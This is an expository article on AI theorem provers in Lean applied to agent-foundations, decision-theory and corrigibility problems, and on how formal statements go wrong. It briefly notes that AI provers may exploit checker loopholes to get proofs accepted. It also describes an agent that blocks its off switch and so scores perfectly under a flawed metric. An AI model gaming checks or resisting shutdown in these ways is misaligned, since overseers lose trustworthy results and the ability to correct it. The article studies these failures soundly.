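# Machine Theorem Proving on Open Problems in Agent Foundations, Decision Theory and Corrigibility

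## What AI provers do and what agent foundations asks

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealized agents: what an agent can know about the world and itself, which preferences are coherent, when one agent can trust another, and whether an agent will let people switch it off. The field grew out of AI safety research, and most of its tools come from logic, probability and game theory. Much of it is still philosophy written in mathematical notation, but some of its open problems are stated precisely enough that a computer could check a proposed solution step by step. AI provers (AI systems that search for proofs) now look for such solutions with little human help.

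### A statement, a proof and a check

Nearly all of this work happens in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in it as code, and a computer checks them. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem swap_halves (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  have hq : q := h.right
  exact ⟨hq, h.left⟩
```

The first line formally states that, for any two propositions `p` and `q`, "q and p" holds given a hypothesis `h` that both hold. Everything after `by` is the proof. The second line takes the right half of `h` and names it `hq`, and the third joins `hq` to the left half in the new order. Each of these steps is a tactic. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lean runs a proof one tactic at a time and tracks the remaining goals; the proof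 is correct when none remain. If the last line had kept the halves in their old order, Lean would have stopped there and reported a proof of `p` where a proof of `q` was required.

Tactics are programs, some of them long and intricate, and they can contain bugs, so Lean does not rely on them to ensure that a proof is correct. A tactic only helps to build a fully explicit proof, which a small separate program, the kernel, then accepts or rejects. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them. The kernel applies the same checks whether a graduate student or a language model wrote the proof.

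One of the two ways around it is the placeholder `sorry`. If someone writes `sorry` in place of a proof, Lean closes the goal and compiles the file with a warning, so a file that compiles may still contain an unproved theorem. The standard way to pose a problem to an AI prover is to give it a file with a finished statement and `sorry` for its proof.

The other is an axiom, a claim that the author of a file simply postulates. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the language's manual, gives the bluntest example. Declare as an axiom that a false proposition is true, and a proof that 2 = 5 follows in one line. The kernel accepts that proof, and rightly, because 2 = 5 does follow. Lean cannot test whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, but it does record which axioms each theorem rests on, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

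- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when one groups objects by some relation, related objects land in the same group.
- `Classical.choice`: one may pick an element from any collection known to be nonempty.

Any other axiom on the list is worth checking. `sorryAx` means that the proof depends on a `sorry`, possibly in a lemma in another file.

Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, Lean's main community library of definitions and proved theorems, rather than starting from the axioms. Mathlib contains the real numbers, graphs, probability measures and much more, and a prover can cite any theorem in it. Someone must define whatever Mathlib lacks before stating a problem that uses it, so the work needed to state a new problem depends on what the library contains. Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems, for instance, is meant for problems that can be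 stated mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, with perhaps a page of extra set-up.

### How an AI prover works

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof made AI provers widely known. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes it as a language model coupled to AlphaZero, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards whatever earned it a reward. AlphaProof is rewarded when Lean accepts its proof, just as AlphaZero was rewarded for winning at chess.

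Training data was scarce because people have written far less mathematics in Lean than in English. The team therefore trained a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, a task known as autoformalization, and gave it around a million of them. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) puts the number of resulting formal statements at 80 million. AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove these statements, so a problem that became false in translation could still be useful, since it had a disproof to find. AlphaProof then trained on each proof that Lean verified, which strengthened it for harder problems.

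The search resembles a game tree, with proof states (the lists of goals still open) as positions and tactics as moves. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains that the model first learned from the human proofs in Mathlib which tactics to try. When a tactic splits one goal into several, the search turns to the hardest first. This makes sense because the proof needs all of them, so work on the easy ones is wasted if the hardest fails.

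At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five human contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. However, people translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and while one solution took minutes, others took up to three days, during which AlphaProof kept training on self-generated variations of the problem. Nature published the method in November 2025.

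Newer provers often skip the special training. The basic agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues built is a general language model in a loop with Lean. The model edits a file containing a statement and a `sorry`, and Lean compiles the file. If compilation fails, the model tries again with the error message in its prompt. If a `sorry` remains when the session ends, the model adds a comment with lessons from the session, and a new session starts from the annotated file.

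A more elaborate version of the agent can also send individual gaps in a proof to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. In one recorded run, the agent worked on problem 125 in a catalogue of questions by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The problem takes the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1, and considers every sum of one number from each set. It asks whether the share of integers up to N that are such sums stays above some fixed positive level as N grows. The model guessed that it does not and broke its argument into four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three. The fourth was the hard one, so the model split off two smaller lemmas about scales at which a power of 3 nearly equals a power of 4. AlphaProof proved those and then the fourth lemma, which settled the question.

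*Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a freely downloadable general model with no special training for proofs solved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, at an average cost of 17 cents each. A later section covers how far such systems have come since 2024.

### What agent foundations asks

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the founding agenda of the field for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its headings include decision theory (how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants), logical uncertainty, "Vingean reflection" (how an agent can reason about another that is smarter than itself) and error-tolerant designs. The last of these covers what researchers now mostly call corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let its overseers correct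 it or shut it down. The problems that someone could plausibly write in Lean fall into nine families:

- Natural latents: if two agents make the same predictions about the world, must the hidden concepts behind their predictions translate into one another?
- Program games: when will two programs that can read each other's source code cooperate, in a game where ordinary players would betray each other?
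- Trust in successors: can an agent justify handing control to a successor whose reasoning it cannot follow in advance?
- Logical induction: how should a reasoner with limited time assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it has neither proved nor refuted?
- Reflective oracles and related constructions: can agents hold accurate beliefs about one another when each is part of the world the others are trying to predict?
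- Coherence theorems: which rules of consistency force an agent to act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some quantity, and what does it lose by breaking them?
- Shutdown and corrigibility: can an agent pursue a goal competently and still neither resist nor seek the use of its off switch?
- Power-seeking: for how many of the goals an agent might have is it best to gather resources and keep options open?
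- Heuristic arguments: when a circuit of logic gates has a property that would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit, must there be a short explanation that a computer can check?

Several of these use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Under these axioms, there is a zero, every number has a successor, and addition and multiplication follow their usual rules. PA also includes induction, the rule that if a property holds for zero, and holds for $n+1$ whenever it holds for $n$, then it holds for every number. PA is relevant to agents because it can express what a given program does when it runs. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so it can be encoded as a number. For any sentence $\varphi$, there is therefore another sentence of arithmetic, written $\Box\varphi$, which states that some number encodes a valid PA proof of $\varphi$.

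*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, distinguishes $\Box\varphi$ from $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi$. $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi$ is a claim made from outside PA that a PA proof of $\varphi$ exists, while $\Box\varphi$ is a sentence inside PA that PA proofs can use as a step. This distinction lets one study an agent that acts on what it can prove, including what it can prove about other agents of the same kind. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, however, if PA proves its own consistency, then PA also proves a contradiction. An agent that reasons only in PA therefore cannot prove its own reasoning consistent unless that reasoning is inconsistent, and most of the difficulty in trusting successors comes from this.

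A Lean project treats PA as an object of study. The author defines formulas and PA proofs as data, much as one would define graphs, and then proves theorems about them in Lean's own logic, which is much stronger than PA. Lean's kernel checks the proofs of these theorems. A result such as "PA proves that these two programs cooperate" therefore involves two proofs, one in PA and one in Lean showing that the PA proof exists, and it is easy to lose track of which system a given axiom belongs to.

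### Why give these problems to a prover

The main attraction of a formally checked proof is that readers don't have to take its author's word that it is correct. Language models write fluent proofs that contain subtle mistakes. Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that finding these mistakes takes expensive expert review, and that one bad intermediate step can invalidate everything that depends on it. "AI without validation is too unreliable to be of use in any serious application," the mathematician Terence Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that informal review will not keep up as arguments from AI systems outgrow what experts can follow, and that formal proof reduces the human work to checking that the statement is the intended one. This saves a lot of work in agent foundations, a small field where few people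 can referee a long argument about self-referential agents.

The check has to be strict, though. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones, because a system under pressure to produce an accepted file may exploit any loophole that works. For high-risk cases, the manual recommends a tool called Comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. Ganguly and colleagues run every proof through Comparator, and their set-up rejects any proof that still contains `sorry` or uses an axiom beyond the usual three.

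Another attraction is that most of these statements contain no facts about particular people. A theorem about utility functions or programs applies to all of them, so a prover can start without surveying anyone's values or obtaining anyone's records. The language model inside the prover was still trained on a great deal of text about people, but the task gives it little use for that knowledge, and persuasiveness has no effect on whether the kernel accepts a proof.

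The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement captures what its author meant. Levine describes the ordinary form of this failure, in which a tool returns a correct proof of something weaker than the mathematician wanted. A worse form can occur in corrigibility. Suppose someone proves in Lean that every agent meeting six conditions will accept shutdown, but the six conditions contradict each other. The theorem is true only because no such agent exists, so the kernel accepts the proof even though the result gives no information about shutdown.

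This risk is modest in number theory, where everyone agrees on what a prime is, but agent foundations has no such agreement. *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes a field without a settled framework, in which researchers do not yet understand the basic objects of study. One of the agenda's questions is how to tell whether a machine-learning system contains an agent. No prover can start on that question until somebody has defined "agent", and the kernel does not check whether the definition is a good one.

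## Choosing a problem: is it exact, and does the library contain its objects?

A prover is useful only on a problem that is exact and whose objects are defined in Lean. A problem is exact if people can agree beforehand on what would count as a proof and what would count as a counterexample. If Mathlib and other libraries lack the objects, somebody has to define them, which has become fairly easy because AI systems now translate whole textbooks into Lean. Making an inexact problem exact can take years, because somebody must first work out what the problem is.

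### What makes a problem exact

The sentence "programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate" is inexact because it could refer to all such programs or only some. If it means that every two such programs cooperate, it is false, since a program can ignore what it reads and always defect. It is true but nearly trivial if it means that some program cooperates with a copy of itself. Levine gives the example of CliqueBot, which cooperates exactly when the opponent's source code matches its own byte for byte. The interesting theorems lie between these readings, and stating one requires naming the programs and specifying which proofs each may search for.

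There are three things to check: whether every term has a definition, whether it is settled which parts of the claim mean "for every" and which mean "there exists", and in what order, and whether other people would recognize a counterexample if someone produced one. Even problems in number theory can be stated inexactly. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), Google DeepMind's paper on its public repository of Lean problems, reports that attempts to write Erdős problem 978 in Lean showed that the original question needed several extra hypotheses.

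Problems that begin with "determine" need extra care, because they ask for an object as well as a proof. The repository handles them with a second `sorry`, which stands for the answer. Suppose the Lean proposition `Cooperate k` means that two copies of some program cooperate when each may search proofs of up to `k` symbols. The question of the smallest sufficient `k` would then look like this:

```lean
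def threshold.answer : ℕ := sorry

@[question value]
theorem threshold : IsLeast {k : ℕ | Cooperate k} threshold.answer := by
  sorry
```

A solver must fill both gaps, but could fill the first with `sInf {k | Cooperate k}`, Lean's expression for the smallest such `k`, and would then only have to prove that some `k` works. The kernel would accept this, but nobody would have learned the number. The README of *Formal Conjectures* warns about such trivial answers and leaves it to people to judge whether an answer is meaningful. Asking for a bound instead often avoids this problem. "The two copies cooperate for every `k` above 10,000" is either true or false, which leaves no room for a trivial answer.

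### Paper theorems, exact open problems and definition-dependent problems

A paper theorem has a published human proof that no computer has checked yet. One example is a result of Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Levine explains with a medical case. An agent chooses between treatments A and B, and a hidden yes-or-no variable affects how well each works. An experimenter sets the hidden variable to "yes" with probability $\alpha$ and watches the agent's choice as $\alpha$ varies. Write $a_1$ and $a_0$ for the agent's implicit estimates of A's cure rate when the variable is "yes" and "no", and $b_1$ and $b_0$ for the same estimates for B. An optimal agent switches treatments at the $\alpha$ where

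$$\alpha a_1 + (1-\alpha)a_0 = \alpha b_1 + (1-\alpha)b_0 .$$

Each observed switch gives the experimenter one equation about what the agent believes, and other interventions give more. The theorem generalizes this method. If an agent responds nearly optimally to every intervention in a large family, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the part of the environment that affects its score. The model is exact if the agent is perfectly optimal. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes coincidences such as exact ties. A Lean author would have to define that phrase precisely and state the regularity assumptions. Levine describes the published proof but mentions no Lean version.

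The prover mostly translates a paper theorem into formal language, but sometimes it has to repair the theorem too. While checking one of Levine's problems in 2026, the model GPT 5.6 Sol found a gap in Andrew Critch's published theorem about cooperation between programs with limited proof search. Critch corrected the hypothesis, and a version of the theorem now has a Lean proof. Other paper theorems have been formalized without such problems. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) announced a Lean proof of a theorem related to debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Irving called it a fairly simple theorem and a fun exercise.

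An exact open problem is an unproved claim whose terms all have definitions, so that people would recognize any proof or counterexample. Levine's first problem, MAIS-01, comes close. It starts from Löb's theorem: if PA proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then PA proves $\varphi$. The problem asks how much longer the second proof must be than the first. Levine leaves the proof system open and asks for the least possible overhead, which is another "determine" question. It becomes exact once someone fixes PA, a way of encoding proofs as numbers, and a particular polynomial $p$, and then asks whether for every sentence $\varphi$ and every $k$

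$$\mathrm{PA} \vdash_{\le k} (\Box\varphi \to \varphi) \quad\text{implies}\quad \mathrm{PA} \vdash_{\le p(k,|\varphi|)} \varphi ,$$

where the subscripts cap the number of symbols in the proof and $|\varphi|$ is the length of $\varphi$. A counterexample would be a single sentence with a short proof of the left side and no proof of the right side within the limit. There are only finitely many strings of that length, so the claim that none of them is a proof has a definite truth value, even if no computer could search them all. Somebody did have to choose an encoding, but that choice affects only the constants. Nobody disputes what a proof in PA is.

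A definition-dependent problem becomes exact only after someone chooses between competing definitions, and here the choice can change the answer. Consider the claim that an agent never gives up anything for information it cannot use. Levine sets out two standard definitions of an agent. On the first, the agent picks the policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected utility. On the second, which comes from theoretical neuroscience, the agent has a distribution $g$ over the observations it would like to receive, and it picks the policy that minimizes

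$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g(x_t)\right] - \sum_t I(z_t; x_t) .$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $z_t$ is the hidden state of the world, and $I(z_t;x_t)$ is the information that the observation carries about the state. If the utility is $\sum_t \log g(x_t)$, minimizing the first sum alone is the same as maximizing expected utility. The second sum rewards the agent for learning about the world whether or not it can ever act on what it learns, so an agent that uses both sums will accept a slightly worse observation in exchange for useless information. The claim is therefore true, with that utility, of an agent that uses only the first sum, and false of one that uses both. A prover could establish both results in an afternoon, but they would not help decide which definition better describes an AI system.

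Much of agent foundations is in this condition. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a mathematician's funding proposal to translate the field's results into Lean, concedes that good definitions and conjectures are scarcer than proofs. Its example is "safe", which has no good mathematical definition.

### What Lean's libraries contain

Mathlib has about 2.1 million lines of code and 308,129 declarations (named definitions and theorems), according to *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026). It covers algebra well but has large gaps in differential geometry. Agent foundations draws mainly on computability, probability, game theory and the logic of arithmetic, which Mathlib covers to quite different extents.

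Mathlib covers computability fairly well. Its *Computable functions* defines a Turing machine, what it means for the machine to produce an output within a given time, and what it means for a function to be computable in polynomial time. One machine step may combine several elementary operations, but only a bounded number, so this definition of polynomial time agrees with the usual one. Mathlib also has the partial recursive functions, which are the functions a program can compute when it is allowed to run forever on some inputs. Mathlib's *Turing degrees* adds oracles, so that a function `f` reduces to `g` if a program can compute `f` with access to the values of `g`.

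That is enough for many statements about programs that predict or simulate one another. But the oracle in this definition is an ordinary function, with one fixed answer to each question. A reflective oracle, which lets agents model each other without contradiction, must answer some questions at random, so it needs a new definition.

Complexity theory proper has been developed outside Mathlib. Complexitylib, a separate Lean library, contains the Cook–Levin theorem (satisfiability of logical formulas is NP-complete), a universal Turing machine that simulates any other with an explicit bound on the slowdown, and the theorem that more time lets a machine solve strictly more problems. These results matter for logical induction because its definition quantifies over all polynomial-time traders.

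In probability Mathlib is stronger. It has:

- kernels, which assign to each state a probability distribution over what happens next;
- martingales, which model a gambler's fortune in a fair game, with their convergence theorem;
- infinite product measures, which one needs to talk about an endless sequence of coin tosses;
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_x r(x)\log\frac{r(x)}{s(x)}$ in the finite case, which measures how badly a distribution $s$ approximates $r$.

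Mathlib covers entropy less fully. It has the entropy of a single biased coin, but the fuller Lean treatment of entropy and mutual information for random variables was developed in a separate project, led by Terence Tao, to formalize the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. This is a small obstacle, since mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the product of their separate distributions, and an author can define it in a line. Coverage seems thin where probability overlaps with computability: programs that toss coins, distributions that a program can approximate, and the universal priors that idealized learners use.

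The logic of arithmetic needs another outside library. Mathlib has first-order formulas and the structures that make them true, but formalizing agents that reason about PA requires PA proofs as objects and $\Box\varphi$ as a sentence of arithmetic. Foundation, a separate Lean project on mathematical logic, provides both and proves Gödel's two incompleteness theorems. MAIS-01 also needs explicit bounds on the lengths of proofs. The Lean version of Critch's theorem, part of a library for program games, uses a purpose-built proof calculus, so it does not supply those bounds for PA.

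### Brouwer and Nash in Lean

The largest change in 2026 was in game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly random, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Nash used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that every finite game has one. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from a suitable shape to itself must leave some point where it is. Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, proved both theorems in 4,768 lines of Lean. Mathlib already had finite sets, continuity, compactness and the standard simplex, which is the set of lists of $n$ nonnegative numbers that sum to 1 (equivalently, the probability distributions over $n$ options). Lyu and Li built the rest, starting from a purely combinatorial theorem of Herbert Scarf.

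The proof starts with a continuous map $f$ from the simplex to itself and a grid of points in the simplex whose coordinates are multiples of $1/l$. It colors each grid point $x$ with some coordinate $i$ for which $x_i \le f(x)_i$. Such a coordinate always exists because the coordinates of $x$ and $f(x)$ both sum to 1, so $f$ cannot decrease all of them. Scarf's theorem then gives a small cluster of grid points, a "colorful room", that carries a full set $C$ of colors. The proof of Scarf's theorem counts doors between rooms. Every internal door joins two rooms and every outside door belongs to one, and the parity of the count implies that the number of colorful rooms is odd, so there is at least one.

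Within a room, each coordinate varies by less than $2(n+1)/l$, and coordinates outside $C$ are smaller than $(n+1)/l$. The rooms shrink as the grid gets finer, so by compactness some sequence of them converges to a point $z$. In the limit, $f(z)_i \ge z_i$ for every color $i$ in $C$, and $z_i = 0$ for all other coordinates. The coordinates of $z$ and of $f(z)$ both sum to 1, so none of these inequalities can be strict, and $f(z) = z$.

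A game with several players needs the theorem for a product of simplices, one per player. Lyu and Li prove this version by embedding the product in one larger simplex and projecting back. They then apply it to a map whose fixed points are exactly the equilibria.

This puts classical game theory within reach of a prover, but not quite reflective oracles. The usual proof that they exist needs a generalization of Brouwer's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces and to maps that send each point to a set of points.

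### What it costs to fill a gap

*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library for research on economics and computation that a language model wrote under Garg's supervision. The library covers 11 papers in full, seven by Garg and four classics of the field, and three more in part. Formalizing one paper used a little less than a week's quota on a $200-a-month subscription, which is worth under $50. A person also has to spend time checking that the statements are right. The work also showed that a strict inequality in one of Garg's theorems holds only if certain success probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an assumption the theorem had left unstated.

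The library's coverage is a fair guide to which problems are likely to be easy. Its largest component, at 50,319 lines, covers probability and random processes, including Markov decision processes. These are the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, and theorems about power-seeking usually use them. The complexity theory component has 463 lines and explicitly assumes some of what it needs. Two of the three unfinished papers still need complexity results that Garg considered out of scope. The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem, a classical coherence theorem, also has a Lean proof, which a later section covers.

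Rammal and colleagues worked on a larger scale. Their system, AutoformBot, translated 26 open-access textbooks into ATLAS, a collection of more than 45,000 declarations and about 500,000 lines of code. One AI agent reads a book and graphs the dependencies between its statements. Worker agents then formalize individual statements, reviewers accept or reject the results, and another agent studies failed attempts and writes advice for the next worker. Each book took about a week, with little or no human help.

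AutoformBot formalized 2,855 of its 4,007 target statements (71.3%). The rate was 98.9% for real analysis and 40.0% for Lie groups. For agent foundations, the most useful books are probably *Theory of Probability*, with 84 of 100 statements formalized, and *Theory of Computation*, with 84 of 118. The team stopped work on each book once further successes became very expensive, so the missing statements tend to be the hard ones.

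In ATLAS's 71.3% figure, a theorem counts as complete if its own proof is sound, even when it cites a lemma whose proof still contains a `sorry`. Running `#print axioms` on an imported theorem would reveal that dependence. It would not reveal the failure that Rammal and colleagues found especially disruptive, in which a worker replaced a difficult basic object with an oversimplified definition and many later theorems then relied on it. The books are also separate projects, so two of them may define the same object in incompatible ways. Problems in this field combine probability, computation and logic, so someone still has to reconcile the definitions from different books.

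### Where exact problems are collected

The *Formal Conjectures* repository is the largest collection of open problems in Lean. As of November 2026 it held 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open research problems and 2,923 solved ones. The others were mostly tests and basic facts about new definitions. Nearly half the statements come from the Erdős problems, and number theory and combinatorics are the most common subjects.

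None of the repository's nine named source collections comes from agent foundations, and game theory is not among its ten largest subjects. Mathematical logic has 120 statements. An isolated agent-foundations problem could be among the 600 statements from papers and preprints or the 206 from miscellaneous sources, but the repository has no visible group of such problems.

DeepMind froze a random sample of 100 open statements from the repository as a benchmark, and 17 of them have since moved to the solved category. Thirteen of those now have formal proofs, one followed from a related result, and three turned out to have been settled in the literature already. OpenAI's Lean proof of a much bigger result, that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time, also used the repository's statement, with only superficial changes. Because the statement was written before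 the proof, OpenAI had no chance to adjust the definitions to suit it. Agent foundations would benefit from writing statements early more than most fields would, because so much in it depends on the definitions.

Google DeepMind's *Ways to contribute* doesn't exclude problems in agent foundations, decision theory or corrigibility. It allows open conjectures from research papers and online discussions. Each needs a link to its source, a subject code and a tag that marks it as open. Contributors may define objects that Mathlib lacks if they add basic tests of how the definitions behave.

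Lionel Levine's Math for AI Safety (MAIS) list is closer to the subject, but its problems are further from being formalized in Lean. Levine announced it as a public repository built from more than 100 pages of open problems that Claude and GPT had written, in eight research agendas. Before the launch, Levine had GPT 5.6 Sol check whether candidate problems were open, well posed and relevant to safety. Levine's survey prints eight of the problems in full. MAIS-01, on the length of Löbian proofs, belongs to agent foundations. MAIS-02 is closely related to that field and concerns how many experiments it takes to recover an agent's causal model when each experiment reveals only a single sampled action. The other six concern what neural networks learn and how training selects it.

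The MAIS problems vary a good deal in exactness. In MAIS-06, the task is to prove or refute a specific claim about small networks that add numbers modulo $p$, with $p = 5$ and nine hidden neurons as the first case. MAIS-07 is definition-dependent by design, since the solver must find the right definition of a geometric quantity before proving anything about it.

The September 2026 survey presents all eight as open. People have been submitting solutions, however, and the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, a collection of machine-checked Lean proofs that Mario Brčić maintains, publishes verdicts on them. (It has no connection with the ATLAS textbooks.)

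A dedicated Lean collection for this field would need someone to write the statements. The Manifund proposal is to write every definition and statement by hand and leave most of the proofs to AI. Candidates for formalization include logical induction and the work of John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. The requested funding is $7,000 to $30,000, and the proposal's page lists no bids.

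## Writing the formal statement and checking that it says what was meant

When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem in the file is true, but it may not mean what its author intended. A statement with this error is called a misformalization. Lean cannot detect the error because the author's intention appears in the file only in comments, if at all, and Lean ignores those.

### How a correct proof can prove the wrong thing

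Contradictory assumptions are the easiest fault to show:

```lean
theorem anything (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : n = 100 := by
  omega
```

No number is both below 3 and above 5. The tactic `omega`, which handles whole-number arithmetic, finds this contradiction and proves the goal, since anything follows from a contradiction. The theorem is vacuous, meaning it is true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. The contradiction is obvious here but easy to miss when a theorem has nine assumptions spread over three files.

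A missing condition can let in a trivial case. One of Ben Green's open problems is whether, given two sets of whole numbers between 1 and $N$, each with at least $N^{0.49}$ members, some member of one plus some member of the other must be composite. Green meant the question for large $N$. An early Lean version in *Formal Conjectures* covered every $N$ from 1 upwards, and $N = 1$ is a counterexample because both sets are $\{1\}$ and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

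Quantifiers in the wrong order change a claim completely. Compare these two:

```lean
∀ e : Environment, ∃ p : Policy, DoesWell p e
∃ p : Policy, ∀ e : Environment, DoesWell p e
```

The first line allows a different policy for each environment, while the second requires one policy that does well in all of them. If one environment rewards pulling the left lever, another rewards pulling the right, and the agent cannot tell which it is in, only the first line is true.

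Lean's own conventions cause trouble too. A function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib sets $x/0 = 0$, and subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, which makes $2 - 5$ equal to 0. If an author stores utilities as natural numbers and defines an agent's gain as `after - before`, Lean will happily confirm that no agent ever has a negative gain, even one that loses everything. Division is more insidious. The probability that an agent resists, given that someone presses its off switch, is

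$$\frac{P(\text{resists and pressed})}{P(\text{pressed})} .$$

An agent that makes the switch impossible to press gets $0/0$, which in Lean is 0, a perfect score.

Finally, a definition can be impossible to satisfy. *Formal Conjectures* once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of $x$, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuous. The corrected version applies the requirement only to coefficients up to the degree.

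### A corrigible agent that cannot exist

Here is an invented example from agent theory. An agent can work or shut down, and it sees whether someone has pressed a button.

```lean
inductive Action
  | work
  | shutDown

structure CorrigibleAgent where
  act : Bool → Action
  value : Action → ℤ
  obeys : act true = .shutDown
  rational : ∀ b a, value a ≤ value (act b)
  driven : value .shutDown < value .work
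```

The function `act` gives the agent's action, with `true` meaning that someone has pressed the button, and `value` gives a score to each action. The other three lines are conditions. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button (`obeys`), it never picks an action that it values less than another (`rational`), and it values work above shutdown, so that it is of some use (`driven`). Each condition sounds reasonable. The theorem then claims that a corrigible agent does no harm, whatever the state of the button and however one measures harm:

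```lean
theorem harmless (A : CorrigibleAgent) (harm : Action → ℤ) (b : Bool) :
    harm (A.act b) = 0 := by
  have h : A.value .work ≤ A.value .shutDown := A.obeys ▸ A.rational true .work
  exact absurd A.driven (not_lt.mpr h)
```

The proof has two lines. After a press the agent shuts down, and by `rational` it values what it does at least as much as working, so the first line derives that it values shutdown at least as much as work. This directly contradicts `driven`, and the second line uses the contradiction to close the goal. The proof contains no `sorry` and no unusual axiom. However, it never uses `harm`, which is a warning sign, and the same two lines would prove any statement, including 2 = 5.

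To expose the fault, somebody only has to try to produce one corrigible agent:

```lean
example : Nonempty CorrigibleAgent := by
  sorry
```

The natural attempt is an agent that works until someone presses the button, values work at 1 and values shutdown at 0. This satisfies `obeys` and `driven`. But `rational`, in the case where someone has pressed the button and the alternative is to work, requires $1 \le 0$. Other numbers fail in the same place, which also shows what is wrong: the agent has a single scale of values for both states of the button. The repair lets the values depend on the button:

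```lean
  value : Bool → Action → ℤ
  rational : ∀ b a, value b a ≤ value b (act b)
  driven : value false .shutDown < value false .work
```

Now the agent can value work at 1 and shutdown at 0 before a press, and swap the two numbers after it. This agent meets every condition. It also refutes `harmless`, because one can choose a measure that gives every action a harm of 1.

### How often this happens

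People have corrected 291 misformalizations in *Formal Conjectures*, and its authors sorted them into six types:

| Type | Cases | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 140 | A wrong quantifier or a dropped hypothesis |
| Semantic | 103 | An overlooked Lean convention, such as 0 being a natural number |
| Implicit convention | 23 | A condition that experts take for granted |
| Reporting | 15 | A problem that changed as later texts repeated it |
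| Syntactic | 9 | A misplaced bracket |
| Mathematical | 1 | A mistake in the original problem |

The 252 misrepresentation, semantic and syntactic cases arose when someone translated a clear text into Lean. Only 39 cases came from problems in the text itself. That share would probably be larger in agent foundations, because its texts leave more undefined than number theory texts do.

These counts of corrections don't give an error rate, but an audit of 100 statements from the same repository, mostly solved problems and tests, found at least 14 that did not match their source. Four were unprovable as written, three were weaker than intended, and the other seven had changed in meaning but were no easier. The repository requires human review of every contribution, so a small field with fewer reviewers would probably have a higher error rate.

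A project carried out in ordinary language shows how much misreading a problem can matter. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports a December 2025 run of a Google DeepMind research agent on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open in Thomas Bloom's online database. The agent wrote its answers in English, and a built-in checker narrowed them to 212. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 solved a different problem, often a trivial one.

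Most of these misreadings came from terminology. Bloom's site sets out its conventions, but nobody had given them to the agent, so it mixed up terms such as strong and weak completeness. In some other cases an omission or copying error had made the problem too easy. For Problem 75, the site had accurately copied the question from a paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated it there, so the agent correctly solved a nontrivial problem that he hadn't meant to ask. Better provers and the kernel can get rid of flawed proofs like the 137, but not the 50 correct proofs of the wrong problem.

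The only mathematical error in the table is in the statement of Erdős problem 728. The problem is to find numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$, with $a$ and $b$ both larger than $\varepsilon n$, such that $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$ and $a + b > n + C \log n$. Taken literally, this is easy for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, because setting $b = n$ makes both products $a!\,n!$, and $a$ can then be as large as we like. The intended problem also requires $a + b < n + C' \log n$, for a second constant $C'$. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how a first AI proof settled one reading of the problem. Participants in the site's forum then worked out which version was intended, and GPT-5.2 Pro extended its argument to cover it.

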